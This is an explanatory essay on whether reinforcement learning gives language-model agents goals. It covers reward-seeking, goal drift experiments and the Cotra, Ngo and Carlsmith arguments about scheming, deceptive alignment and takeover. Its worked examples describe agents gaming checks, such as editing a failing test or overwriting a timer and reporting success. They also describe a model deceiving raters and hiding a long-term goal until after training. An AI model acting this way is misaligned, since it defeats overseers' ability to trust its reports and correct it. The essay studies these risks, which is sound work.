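| Source of reward | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known answer | search questions in TRACE and Self-Credit | whether the agent reached the answer by sound methods |
| Tests or other program checks | repairing software and using a command line in QwenGyre | faults that no test covers |
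| A judging model | building repositories in QwenGyre, where another Alibaba model scores the code using independently written tests | whatever the judge overlooks |
| The user's next message | OpenClaw-RL | mistakes the user has not noticed |

Only the last row takes its reward from people's reactions. Human raters would find it hard to supply rewards on the scale of the other rows. If a person spent half an hour on each of the 24,600 attempts in Alibaba's run with the smaller model, rating them all would take about 12,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. A reward model trained on fewer human judgments could score many attempts, as it did for the backflip. But people would first have to judge large programs reliably, and the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues struggled to judge single programs in ten minutes each.

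People still influence the reward indirectly, by writing the tests, task descriptions and rubrics. A judging model may also have learned some of its standards from human preferences. Developers can add a separate preference stage for tone and style, as in the Rufus-Air recipe. During the long task, though, the agent usually learns to satisfy a check that someone wrote in advance. If the check tests only whether the finished program works, an agent that deletes a colleague's files along the way earns the same reward as one that leaves them alone.

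## What it would mean for a trained language model to have a goal

Suppose a coding agent has one failing test, for a function that calculates age from a date of birth. The test expects 41, but the function returns 40. The agent changes 41 to 40 in the test file, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. One observer might say that the agent wanted to pass the tests, and another that it wanted reward. "Goal" has at least five senses here, and they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next time.

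### Five senses of "goal"

The training objective is the quantity that the developers' algorithm increases. If training gave a reward of 1 whenever all tests passed, editing a test to make it pass received the same reward as repairing the function, and training may have made both more common. That would explain how the agent came to edit tests, but not what goal the trained agent has, if any.

A prompted goal comes from the instructions. If the user wrote "make all the tests pass", the agent achieved that goal, though presumably not in the way the user intended.

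A character's goal is the goal of someone the network is portraying. For example, pre-training text depicts many hurried programmers, and the network may be continuing the story of one who wants to close the ticket quickly and stop working.

A goal learned in training is stored in the weights and affects behaviour across many prompts and characters. Training may have produced a general tendency to make tests pass by any means that works.

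Reward-seeking means choosing actions because they are likely to score well. A reward-seeking agent edits a test because it expects its score to depend only on the test results, and it would stop trying to pass the tests if they no longer affected the score.

The table shows what each sense predicts after two different changes.

| Sense of "goal" | The user forbids changes to the tests | A protected copy of the original tests now decides the score, and the agent knows this |
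| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | no prediction without knowing what training rewarded in such cases | no change by itself, but further training would make edits rarer |
| Prompted goal | the agent repairs the function | the agent may still edit the visible test if the instructions ask only for visible passes |
| Character's goal | a conscientious programmer obeys, while a dishonest one may cheat and hide it | depends on whether the character cares about the score |
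| Trained-in goal of passing tests | the agent looks for another trick, such as making the function return 41 for this one birthday | the agent may still edit the visible test |
| Reward-seeking | the agent obeys if it expects the scorer to penalise disobedience | the agent repairs the function |

These senses of having a goal can overlap. A character can be a reward-seeker, and training can build a general tendency to follow prompts into the weights. The agent may also have edited the test out of habit, without any goal. If someone locked the test file, an agent acting from habit would keep trying to edit it, while an agent with a goal would look for another way to get the same result. The original edit fits all these explanations, so on its own it is little evidence for any of them.

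### Base models as simulators

Early writers on AI safety often sorted future systems into agents, genies and oracles. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions (Astral Codex Ten, *janus simulators*). In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that GPT models are none of these. They do not seem to pursue one aim in everything they write, but a suitable prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. Janus calls such a model a simulator, and the people and things it portrays simulacra.

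*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt is the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself for months. The base model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To predict this, the network has to represent what David wants and how such a reference would help him get it. David has a goal in the story, but the network would presumably have continued a story about a generous David just as readily.

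In the failing-test example, a base model given a careful engineer's work log would likewise tend to continue it with a repair, while one given a careless engineer's log might continue it with an edit to the test.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that pre-training teaches the network to portray many characters, and that post-training leaves this arrangement largely in place while selecting and refining one character, the Assistant. In their view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

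Suppose the network starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 10% probability that it is a corner-cutter. A conscientious programmer edits a failing test 1% of the time and a corner-cutter 50% of the time. If training reinforces an edited test, Bayes' rule gives the corner-cutter a new probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85$$

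Real training moves in much smaller steps, but the direction would be the same. A character that cuts corners probably also exaggerates in reports, so reinforcing one bad habit could strengthen others. If the user had asked for the test to be changed, both characters would almost always have complied, and the example would have barely changed the probabilities.

Models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, but models did not become broadly misaligned when researchers explicitly asked for insecure code in the training prompts. In GPT-4o, researchers traced the change mainly to an internal feature that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model* that human-like behaviour seems to be the default for AI assistants, and that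 the company would not know how to train one that isn't human-like.

On the rival account, reinforcement learning turns the network itself into an optimiser whose aims belong to no character. This is clearly possible for some networks. Programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights had no characters to portray, so their pursuit of victory came entirely from training. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the same would happen in language models. First, if post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, it is unlikely to create a new kind of agency. Second, a network that can already portray agents with many different aims can satisfy the training objective by reusing that ability, which is probably easier than developing another.

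The first reason weakens as developers do more reinforcement learning, and the evidence that post-training only elicits abilities was already mixed. Marks and colleagues expect larger training runs to create more opportunities for agency outside any character, but their impression is that their model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

They also describe a possibility between the two accounts, in which training changes how the network chooses among characters. Suppose developers train a model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar, or it could normally portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so no character lies, but the system still conceals what it knows.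 A coding model could likewise portray a careful programmer most of the time and a careless one whenever an honest fix looks difficult. Studying either programmer alone would not reveal the tendency to get tests passing, because that tendency comes from how the network switches between them.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, and which broke off just before the result. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem about dice. If it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

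A model that only predicted what users write should not favour heads, but the result has several possible explanations. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or training may have made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence so far shows which explanation is right.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

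Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent without normally becoming what the agent is after. He is discussing policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which each update has roughly the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Reward enters only through the advantage $A$. The network normally doesn't receive $A$ as an input, and it can improve without representing it.

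In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot, strengthening the computations active at that moment, which concern the trash, the bin and the movement of its arm. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but its training has given it no reason to press the button. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

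Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim for it, because training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always comes with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and the only red object is also there. The agent would earn the same reward whether it aimed for reward, for the place or for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that care only about it.

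This reply removes one argument for expecting reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out. If passing tests always earns the reward, training alone doesn't favor an agent that aims to pass tests over one that aims for reward.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. Turner accepts that some methods provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents do not meet, such as trying every action. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2022, Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

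A pretrained model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and unit tests before it receives its first reward. While working on the failing test, it may write in its reasoning that the scorer only checks whether the tests pass. If it then edits the test and receives a reward, the update can strengthen both that reasoning and the edit. Turner accepts this point in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before a system had learned what reward was, and he withdraws that argument for language models.

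Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a model trained in the ordinary way, when it could have only one of a finished task and a higher reward signal, chose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model can also seek reward without tampering, by choosing ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, and Turner says there are no experimental data on that.

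Part of the dispute is about which step in training counts as reward. In a coding task, the code affects the test results, the results affect the score, and the score affects the update. An agent could repair the code, edit the test, overwrite the recorded results or alter the stored score. Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, describes a model that cheats as optimising for something like passing the tests, which he distinguishes from optimising for reward. One reader of the later essay doubts that this distinction is natural, and mentions a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero.

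Another reader suggests that o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, "wants" to solve the task, where "solving" it can include tampering with test code. On this view, o3 would not short-circuit its own reward mechanism if it could, but its goal is still closer to the reward than to what the user intended. The reader thinks that if this trend continues, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking would.

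### Goal-directedness relative to ability

A model that does a job badly may lack the ability or may not be using the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieved with what their abilities should have allowed:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

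$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and the model could build one of 17 cm but builds one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

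In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm high, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this to about 4%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 towers to calculate how well the model would do if it estimated every block's height that accurately.

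The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower anyway. The length of the text did not explain the drop in performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to score slightly below 1 when they had to gather information. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

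The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Models that ranked high also tended to rebuild a tower that kept falling down, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. This suggests the measure captures a fairly general trait, at least in tasks with blocks.

But a low score does not show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. A model could therefore put less effort into the prompted goal because training gave it a goal of being brief.

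### Drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models keep to an assigned goal over a long task. The model managed a simulated stock portfolio in quarterly steps. Its goal, given in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, none of which contained a direct instruction to switch.

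The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, with 20 runs per setting.

With a plain system prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The two more capable models drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the two smaller ones. All the models drifted more from profit than from low emissions. A trained-in preference for protecting the environment could explain this, but so could more persuasive emails on that side, and the results fit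 both explanations. Messages also worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by pointing out that higher profits would help pension funds, which suggests that the models' helpfulness training was competing with the prompt.

In a harder version, the system prompt set low emissions as the goal but told the agent to pursue profit until a certain condition was met and then sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to the emissions goal almost perfectly, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never showed drift in what it bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents generally drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

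To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with the same meaningless sentence, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents tend to repeat the behavior in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. An agent that keeps buying oil stocks after 64 quarters of buying them may therefore not have adopted profit as its goal.

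*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) supports this for newer models. It repeated the trading simulation and found most leading models robust to direct pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued that agent's behaviour. This matters for long projects in which one agent takes over another's work. An agent that inherits a project full of edited tests may edit more tests, even if it would not have started editing them itself.

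### What such tests cannot distinguish

These experiments all assign a goal in the prompt and measure how well the model pursues it. A model that kept to its assigned goal of low emissions for 90,000 tokens might have been following instructions, playing a conscientious fund manager, or expecting obedience to score well. Arike and colleagues say they did not investigate goals that models acquire in training, and Everitt and colleagues state the same limitation.

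Looking inside the model may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes that try to read an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. An agent that goes the wrong way because it is mistaken about where it is can still be acting sensibly towards its goal. But a plan to edit the test file would look much the same whether the agent's goal was to pass the tests or to get reward.

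Asking the model about its goals is easier, and in Arike and colleagues' experiment the goals that models stated at the end matched their measured drift well. But a stated goal can also come from stories in the training data. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in fiction and essays about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training had given it such a goal. Mentions of reward in a model's reasoning are also hard to interpret, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating training text about AI systems.

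To separate the explanations for the failing test, researchers would have to vary the instructions and the scorer independently. For example, the user could ask for an honest repair while a file in the project shows that the scorer counts only visible passes. This would be a better experiment than telling the agent that hidden tests decide the score, which an obedient agent could take as a hint about what the user wants. An agent that follows the user is behaving as expected if its goal comes from the prompt, while one that follows the file is behaving like a reward-seeker. A dishonest character might also follow the file, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many prompts and change what the file says is rewarded, to see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

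### Goals in writing

In some agents, the software around the language model stores goals, plans and observations as ordinary sentences and puts the relevant ones into the prompt at each step. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that these language agents are safer than agents that get their goals from reinforcement learning, because people can state the goal in plain language and read the agent's plans.

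If a language agent edits a test, its developer can open the memory file and may find an entry such as "get all tests passing by noon". The developer can then change that goal with one edit. If the goal was trained in, the developer has to run experiments like the ones above to find it, train the model further to change it, and then repeat the experiments to check whether the change worked.

This advantage depends on how far the written goal controls what the agent does. In the trading simulation, the system prompt never changed, but the agents drifted. The network's training also affects its behavior. If months of practice on coding tasks have rewarded passing tests, the tendencies built up by that practice may work against an instruction to leave the tests alone. The argument for language agents is therefore strongest when the network has learned mainly to follow instructions, and weaker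 when it has had a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

Written goals can also last longer than anyone intended. If the software keeps the memory file after a task ends, the agent can carry the goal into the next task, even if training has put no lasting goal in its weights.

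## The argument from reinforcement learning to long-term goals, premise by premise

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning on long tasks is likely to produce a lasting goal in the network's weights. Such a goal would be much harder to find and remove than one written in a memory file, which can be deleted. If these researchers are right, a developer who only wanted a system that does its work well could get one with goals that extend beyond that work.

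Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), presents the argument as a story about a fictional company called Magma, which trains a network called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue more generally and draw on experiments with neural networks. Both versions start with a network that has learned to predict data, and then apply reinforcement learning, largely from human feedback, on a wide range of tasks. To get from there to long-term goals, four things have to be true:

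1. Pre-training supplies the knowledge an agent needs.
2. Reward on long tasks selects for pursuing ends over many steps.
3. The network learns a general goal, as opposed to a set of habits for particular tasks.
4. That goal reaches beyond the episode.

The first two are enough for a competent agent. Suppose an agent maintains a piece of software for a week and gets a score on Friday evening. On Monday it plans for Friday, uses what it has read about databases, and recovers when an update fails. None of this requires it to care what happens after Friday. An agent with a lasting goal might also spend part of Friday setting up a hidden account to use next month. The account adds nothing to the score, and the two agents could score equally well.

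Goals with no end date are worrying because they would give a system a continuing reason to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which means that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive, but they add that this reason lasts only until it has delivered the coffee.

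### Alex and the training game

Cotra assumes the first two claims and asks what would follow if the training worked. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, games and business advice, with rewards from human judgments and automatic measures.

A system able to advance science by itself would understand its own situation. Cotra compares Alex to an associate at a law firm who knows that how much she drinks after work will affect whether she makes partner. Alex would know what raters look for and where they go wrong, and it would sometimes get less reward for being honest. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored better by keeping quiet. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to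 mean doing whatever scores best, including deceiving the raters when that raises its score.

The obvious precautions do not remove the incentive to manipulate raters. More careful raters are harder to fool, but training still rewards fooling them where it is possible. Honesty gets as much reward as manipulation only if training never puts Alex in a situation where it could tell that manipulation would get more.

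Magma then releases many copies of Alex, and their research soon moves faster than people can follow. At some point, Alex can expect more reward from taking control of the reward than from continuing to please people. If Alex has some other motive, human control probably interferes with acting on that too. Cotra considers a takeover more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to build them, and developers take only basic precautions.

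The story's account of reward has a weak point. Cotra says that training maximises reward up to the end of the current episode, but the takeover is supposed to keep Alex's rewards high indefinitely. If an episode lasted a week, an agent that cared only about its reward in that episode would gain from seizing a data centre only if the seizure raised its reward before the week ended. It would have no reason to prepare this week for a seizure next year. Cotra acknowledges that "maximize reward" is ambiguous, and thinks that most interpretations favour a takeover once Alex is powerful enough. That may be right for an agent that could take over within a single episode. But preparing over many episodes requires a goal that extends beyond one episode, so the argument depends on showing where such a goal would come from.

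### Whether predicting text teaches a model about the world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the claim that pre-training supplies the right kind of knowledge. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He thinks people have models of the world, and language models only mimic the people.

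Sutton gave two main reasons. The first is that a language model does not adjust when something unexpected happens. If asked, it can predict what a user is likely to say next, but if the user says something else, the model learns nothing from it. The second is that it has no goal. Patel suggested that its goal was to predict the next token, and Sutton replied that this is not a real goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one reply right and another wrong, so a model cannot learn which of its beliefs are correct.

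Patel answered that imitation supplies a prior, a stock of reasonable ways to approach a problem. A model that starts with these gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then build on the successes. Sutton objected to the word "prior", saying that a prior is an initial belief about some truth and that language modelling does not define any truth for the belief to be about.

The experiments on small models described earlier support Patel's practical point. Reinforcement learning made little or no progress when the starting model never solved a problem, but a few rare successes were sometimes enough for it to begin improving. Whether the starting point counts as knowledge does not matter here. Once a developer adds a reward, some replies are right and others wrong, which is the distinction Sutton said was missing. Sutton made an exception for mathematics, where he agreed that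 a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He called this closer to computation, and said the empirical world is different because a learner has to find out the consequences of its actions.

The training text also contains some consequences of actions. A log of a programmer's session shows each command followed by what the computer printed, so a network that predicts the log well has to predict both the commands and the output. But the log records somebody else's actions, and it may contain no case like the one the agent's own actions will create. People also rarely write down things like how a particular customer reacted to a new price. Reinforcement learning does not fully solve this problem, because it normally adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens that the agent writes. A tool's unexpected output affects the weights only through its effect on the reward.

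Sutton's objection is therefore strongest where there is little text to learn from and feedback is slow. If he is right, agents built on language models would be weaker than their developers hope, at least in those areas, and therefore less dangerous. His objection is less reassuring about AI in general, because his own proposal is a system that learns throughout its life from a single stream of sensation, action and reward, and changes its actions to get more reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton describe possible agents of this kind, such as a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and exercise for months and adapts to what works.

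Such a stream has no point at which scoring stops. The discount factor limits the horizon instead, because a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the figures are 99% and 90%. A developer who chose $\gamma = 0.9999$ would be training directly for distant results, and the argument would no longer need a separate explanation of how a goal came to outlast the episode.

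### Planning over many steps

The best-supported premise is that long tasks select for pursuing goals over many steps. Rewarding finished projects favours whatever behaviour finishes them, including keeping to a plan. Ngo and colleagues expect planning to spread for this reason. Planning makes good use of limited data, and people rely on it in fields where early choices affect much later results.

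In this argument, a network plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain outcomes. Some systems are built to do this. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, learned one network that predicted the next state and another that predicted reward. At each step it generated many possible sequences of actions, predicted where each would lead, and used those predictions to improve its plan. A language model has no such separate parts, but the necessary elements can develop without being built in. In a simple car-racing game, networks trained only to get reward also learned to predict the results of their actions.

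PlaNet also illustrates why planning does not determine how far into the future a system's goal extends. A system's goal and its planning horizon can be set separately. PlaNet planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and its developers could have changed that number without changing the part that predicted reward.

In line with his suggestion that people use the same mental machinery to plan over any timescale, Schulman told Patel that models might suddenly become able to handle much longer tasks once they reached a certain level.

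On Schulman's account, a model could learn to plan from week-long projects and then apply the skill to any period it can describe. Training only on short episodes would therefore not guarantee that a model couldn't plan for a century.

### Habits or a general goal

A network can earn reward on many tasks without having a goal that covers them all. It might have separate habits for repairing tests, searching the web and writing reports. The argument depends on the network having a more unified goal, since a habit of running tests before committing code gives an agent no reason to do anything when there is no code.

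Ngo and colleagues expect unified goals because networks already generalise well beyond their fine-tuning data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions mainly in English, but it also followed instructions in French. This suggests it had learned something like obedience rather than a list of English requests. Models trained on some algorithmic tasks can also solve longer versions than any they saw in training.

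Schulman described a similar case to Patel. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. After OpenAI added about 30 examples of responses explaining that the model could not do such things, its responses also acknowledged limitations the examples had not covered.

These cases are good evidence that training can change a general disposition with very little data, but weaker evidence of a goal. Admitting that one cannot send email is a trait, and a model could extend it to requests for taxis because it has a more accurate representation of the assistant it is portraying. To show that the model has a goal, researchers would have to find that it took different actions in different circumstances to bring about the same result.

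Training on varied tasks makes a network less likely to learn a collection of separate habits. Cotra points out that a network can succeed on one narrow kind of text by memorising, but needs deeper principles to predict many kinds very accurately. The same should apply to training with reward, because a separate habit for each of a million tasks would take far more capacity than one procedure that works on all of them.

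But that procedure could be "work out what the user wants and do it". Such an agent would be general, but its aim would change with each new prompt. Ngo and colleagues also count a disposition to follow instructions as a broad goal, and they would welcome it. So the argument also has to explain why training might produce some other goal. Their rule of thumb is that a network is more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it correlates more consistently with reward, and they describe three ways that pursuing the wrong goal can correlate with reward.

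If the rewards contain a consistent mistake, as when raters reward whatever convinces them, the model may learn a goal that matches the mistake. It may also learn to pursue the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number recorded for each episode, or something that merely accompanies success. More money, computing power or access helps with many jobs, so training could repeatedly strengthen a drive to acquire them.

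A toy experiment shows the last possibility. An agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key to open each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use.

The agent was still competent, but it had learned a goal that fitted the training levels as well as the intended one did. However, the game was small and had few possible goals to confuse. A language model trained on many kinds of job will have met cases in which extra access, the counterpart of the game's extra keys, is useless. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake is possible but provides little evidence about how often it would happen. A model can also learn several goals at once, as Ngo and colleagues accept. A drive to acquire access might coexist with honesty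 and obedience, and the model's behavior in a new situation would then depend largely on which goal took priority.

### Whether the goal outlasts the episode

Schulman's reasons for thinking ordinary RLHF is safe also count against the idea that it gives models far-reaching aims. When he spoke to Patel, the coding job he had in mind was a small web application built with Flask, a programming toolkit. It is hard to see why a model would decide that it had to take over the world before it could build one.

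The example covers well-specified tasks with a natural end. A web application has to work, and beyond some point more power does not make it work better. Schulman acknowledged that "make money" has no such point. The same is true of "maximise the number of users" and "find new drugs". Companies have strong reasons to give agents goals like these.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, objects to the step from reward to lasting goals. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he agreed that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But he expected training episodes to last a week or a month at most, not a year, so the natural prediction was that a model would learn to seek a high score within that time. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah thought it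 plausible that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, which is why he works on the problem, but he did not think people should expect it by default.

Wiblin's summary of the interview gives the limit as a week "for now", which sounds like a report of current practice, but in the transcript Shah makes a looser forecast. Either figure is long compared with the training that developers have described in detail, such as Alibaba's software projects, where an attempt took about two hours on average.

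Some of Ngo and colleagues' reasons for expecting broader goals apply even if episodes stay short. First, a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more easily than "follow instructions until a certain time step", and the limit adds nothing useful if the model never acts after that time in training. Second, humans provide a precedent, since people grow up seeking the approval of those around them, and some then pursue the approval of strangers or of generations not yet born.

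The human comparison is suggestive but imprecise, because children live with the consequences of their behaviour for years and are not reset between episodes, as a model in training is. The point about simplicity is better, though nobody has measured which of the two goals would be simpler for a large network. A goal that ends with the project may also be simple, since the end is often part of the task itself and a model trained on text about contractors has learned that jobs end.

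A small calculation shows what training would and would not correct. Suppose a network could become either of two agents. One wants the software in good order on Friday. The other wants it in good order for years, and spends part of the week on work that pays off later. This costs it 0.05 points of Friday's score. Suppose also that the lasting goal is simpler, so that at the start the odds favour it by nine to one. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds by $e^{\text{difference in reward}/\beta}$. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, this gives

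$$\frac{9}{1} \times e^{-0.05/0.02} \approx 0.74$$

The probability of the lasting goal falls from 90% to about 42%. If the second agent lost nothing on Friday, the probability would stay at 90%. If developers scored the software three months later, the extra work would presumably earn reward and the probability would rise.

The numbers here are invented, and real networks do not contain two finished agents from which training selects one. But the calculation shows that short episodes penalise a lasting goal only to the extent that it reduces reward within the episode. Much of the work that keeps software in good order for years also helps on Friday. Shah's conclusion follows if models tend to learn the goal that fits the reward most exactly, including its end date, but not from the length of the episode alone, because both goals may earn the same reward.

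Schulman's remark about timescales concerns the ability to plan rather than long-term goals, so it doesn't count against Shah as well. A consultant can spend a week planning a client's pension for the next 30 years and never think about it again. A model trained on week-long projects could similarly plan for decades without having long-term goals of its own.

### Two kinds of episode and two sources of lasting goals

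The boundary of an episode is also less clear than "a week" suggests. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural, such as a game, a conversation or a software project. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actually pushes the model to improve results. "Beyond-episode" goals concern what happens after the incentivised episode.

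When developers choose among finished models, they can select for results over a longer period than the formal training episode, as when a company releases whichever chatbot keeps users coming back. If developers train ten versions of the software agent on week-long projects and keep the one whose projects are in the best state after three months, the process favours agents that look further ahead than their week-long episodes. Anyone who relies on short episodes for safety would therefore have to examine how developers choose between models, as well as how long each episode lasts.

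Carlsmith then distinguishes two sources of beyond-episode goals. In the first, the goal develops independently of the training game. A model might learn to want well-maintained software, with no time limit, because that goal was simple and fitted the reward. Only later would it realise that scoring well now would help it pursue the goal after training. In the second, the training game itself produces the goal. If good scores lead to influence later, a model that wants something in the distant future has a strong motive to score well, so training could strengthen that goal.

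On this second route, a long-term goal competes with short-term ones. A model whose goal is a high score this week has the same motive to perform well, and it does not have to reason about the distant future to find it. If the two goals led to identical behaviour, training would not favour either, so the long-term goal would need some other advantage, such as being easier to reach from the network's existing state. The first route does not have this problem, and the claims about simplicity and generalisation mostly support that route.

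*Scheming AIs* uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith observes that if this strategy works, a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate it. The content of the goal would then hardly matter for behaviour in training. A model that wanted well-maintained software for ever and one that wanted as many paperclips as possible could both decide to get perfect scores for now.

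### How a long-term goal could survive training

Ngo and colleagues explain why further training might fail to remove such a goal. Suppose the reward favours finishing the job, but the model has acquired a goal that favours collecting passwords. If the model looks only one step ahead, it collects the passwords and scores badly, so training changes it until it finishes the job. But a model that looks far ahead and understands that it is in training finishes the job from the start. Because it scores well, training does little to change it, and it can collect passwords after training ends.

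They call this deceptive alignment. The model in the example has a long-term goal before it starts to protect it, so the mechanism explains only how such a goal could persist. The earlier steps of the argument have to explain how the goal arises.

The argument also depends on the model being able to tell training from use. Ngo and colleagues tested a related ability in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about its own architecture and training, and it correctly identified whether each news article in a test came from the period covered by its pre-training data. Recognising recent news is easier than recognising a carefully built imitation of real work, and they stress that they tested only the former. But nothing suggests that the ability will stay at its 2023 level.

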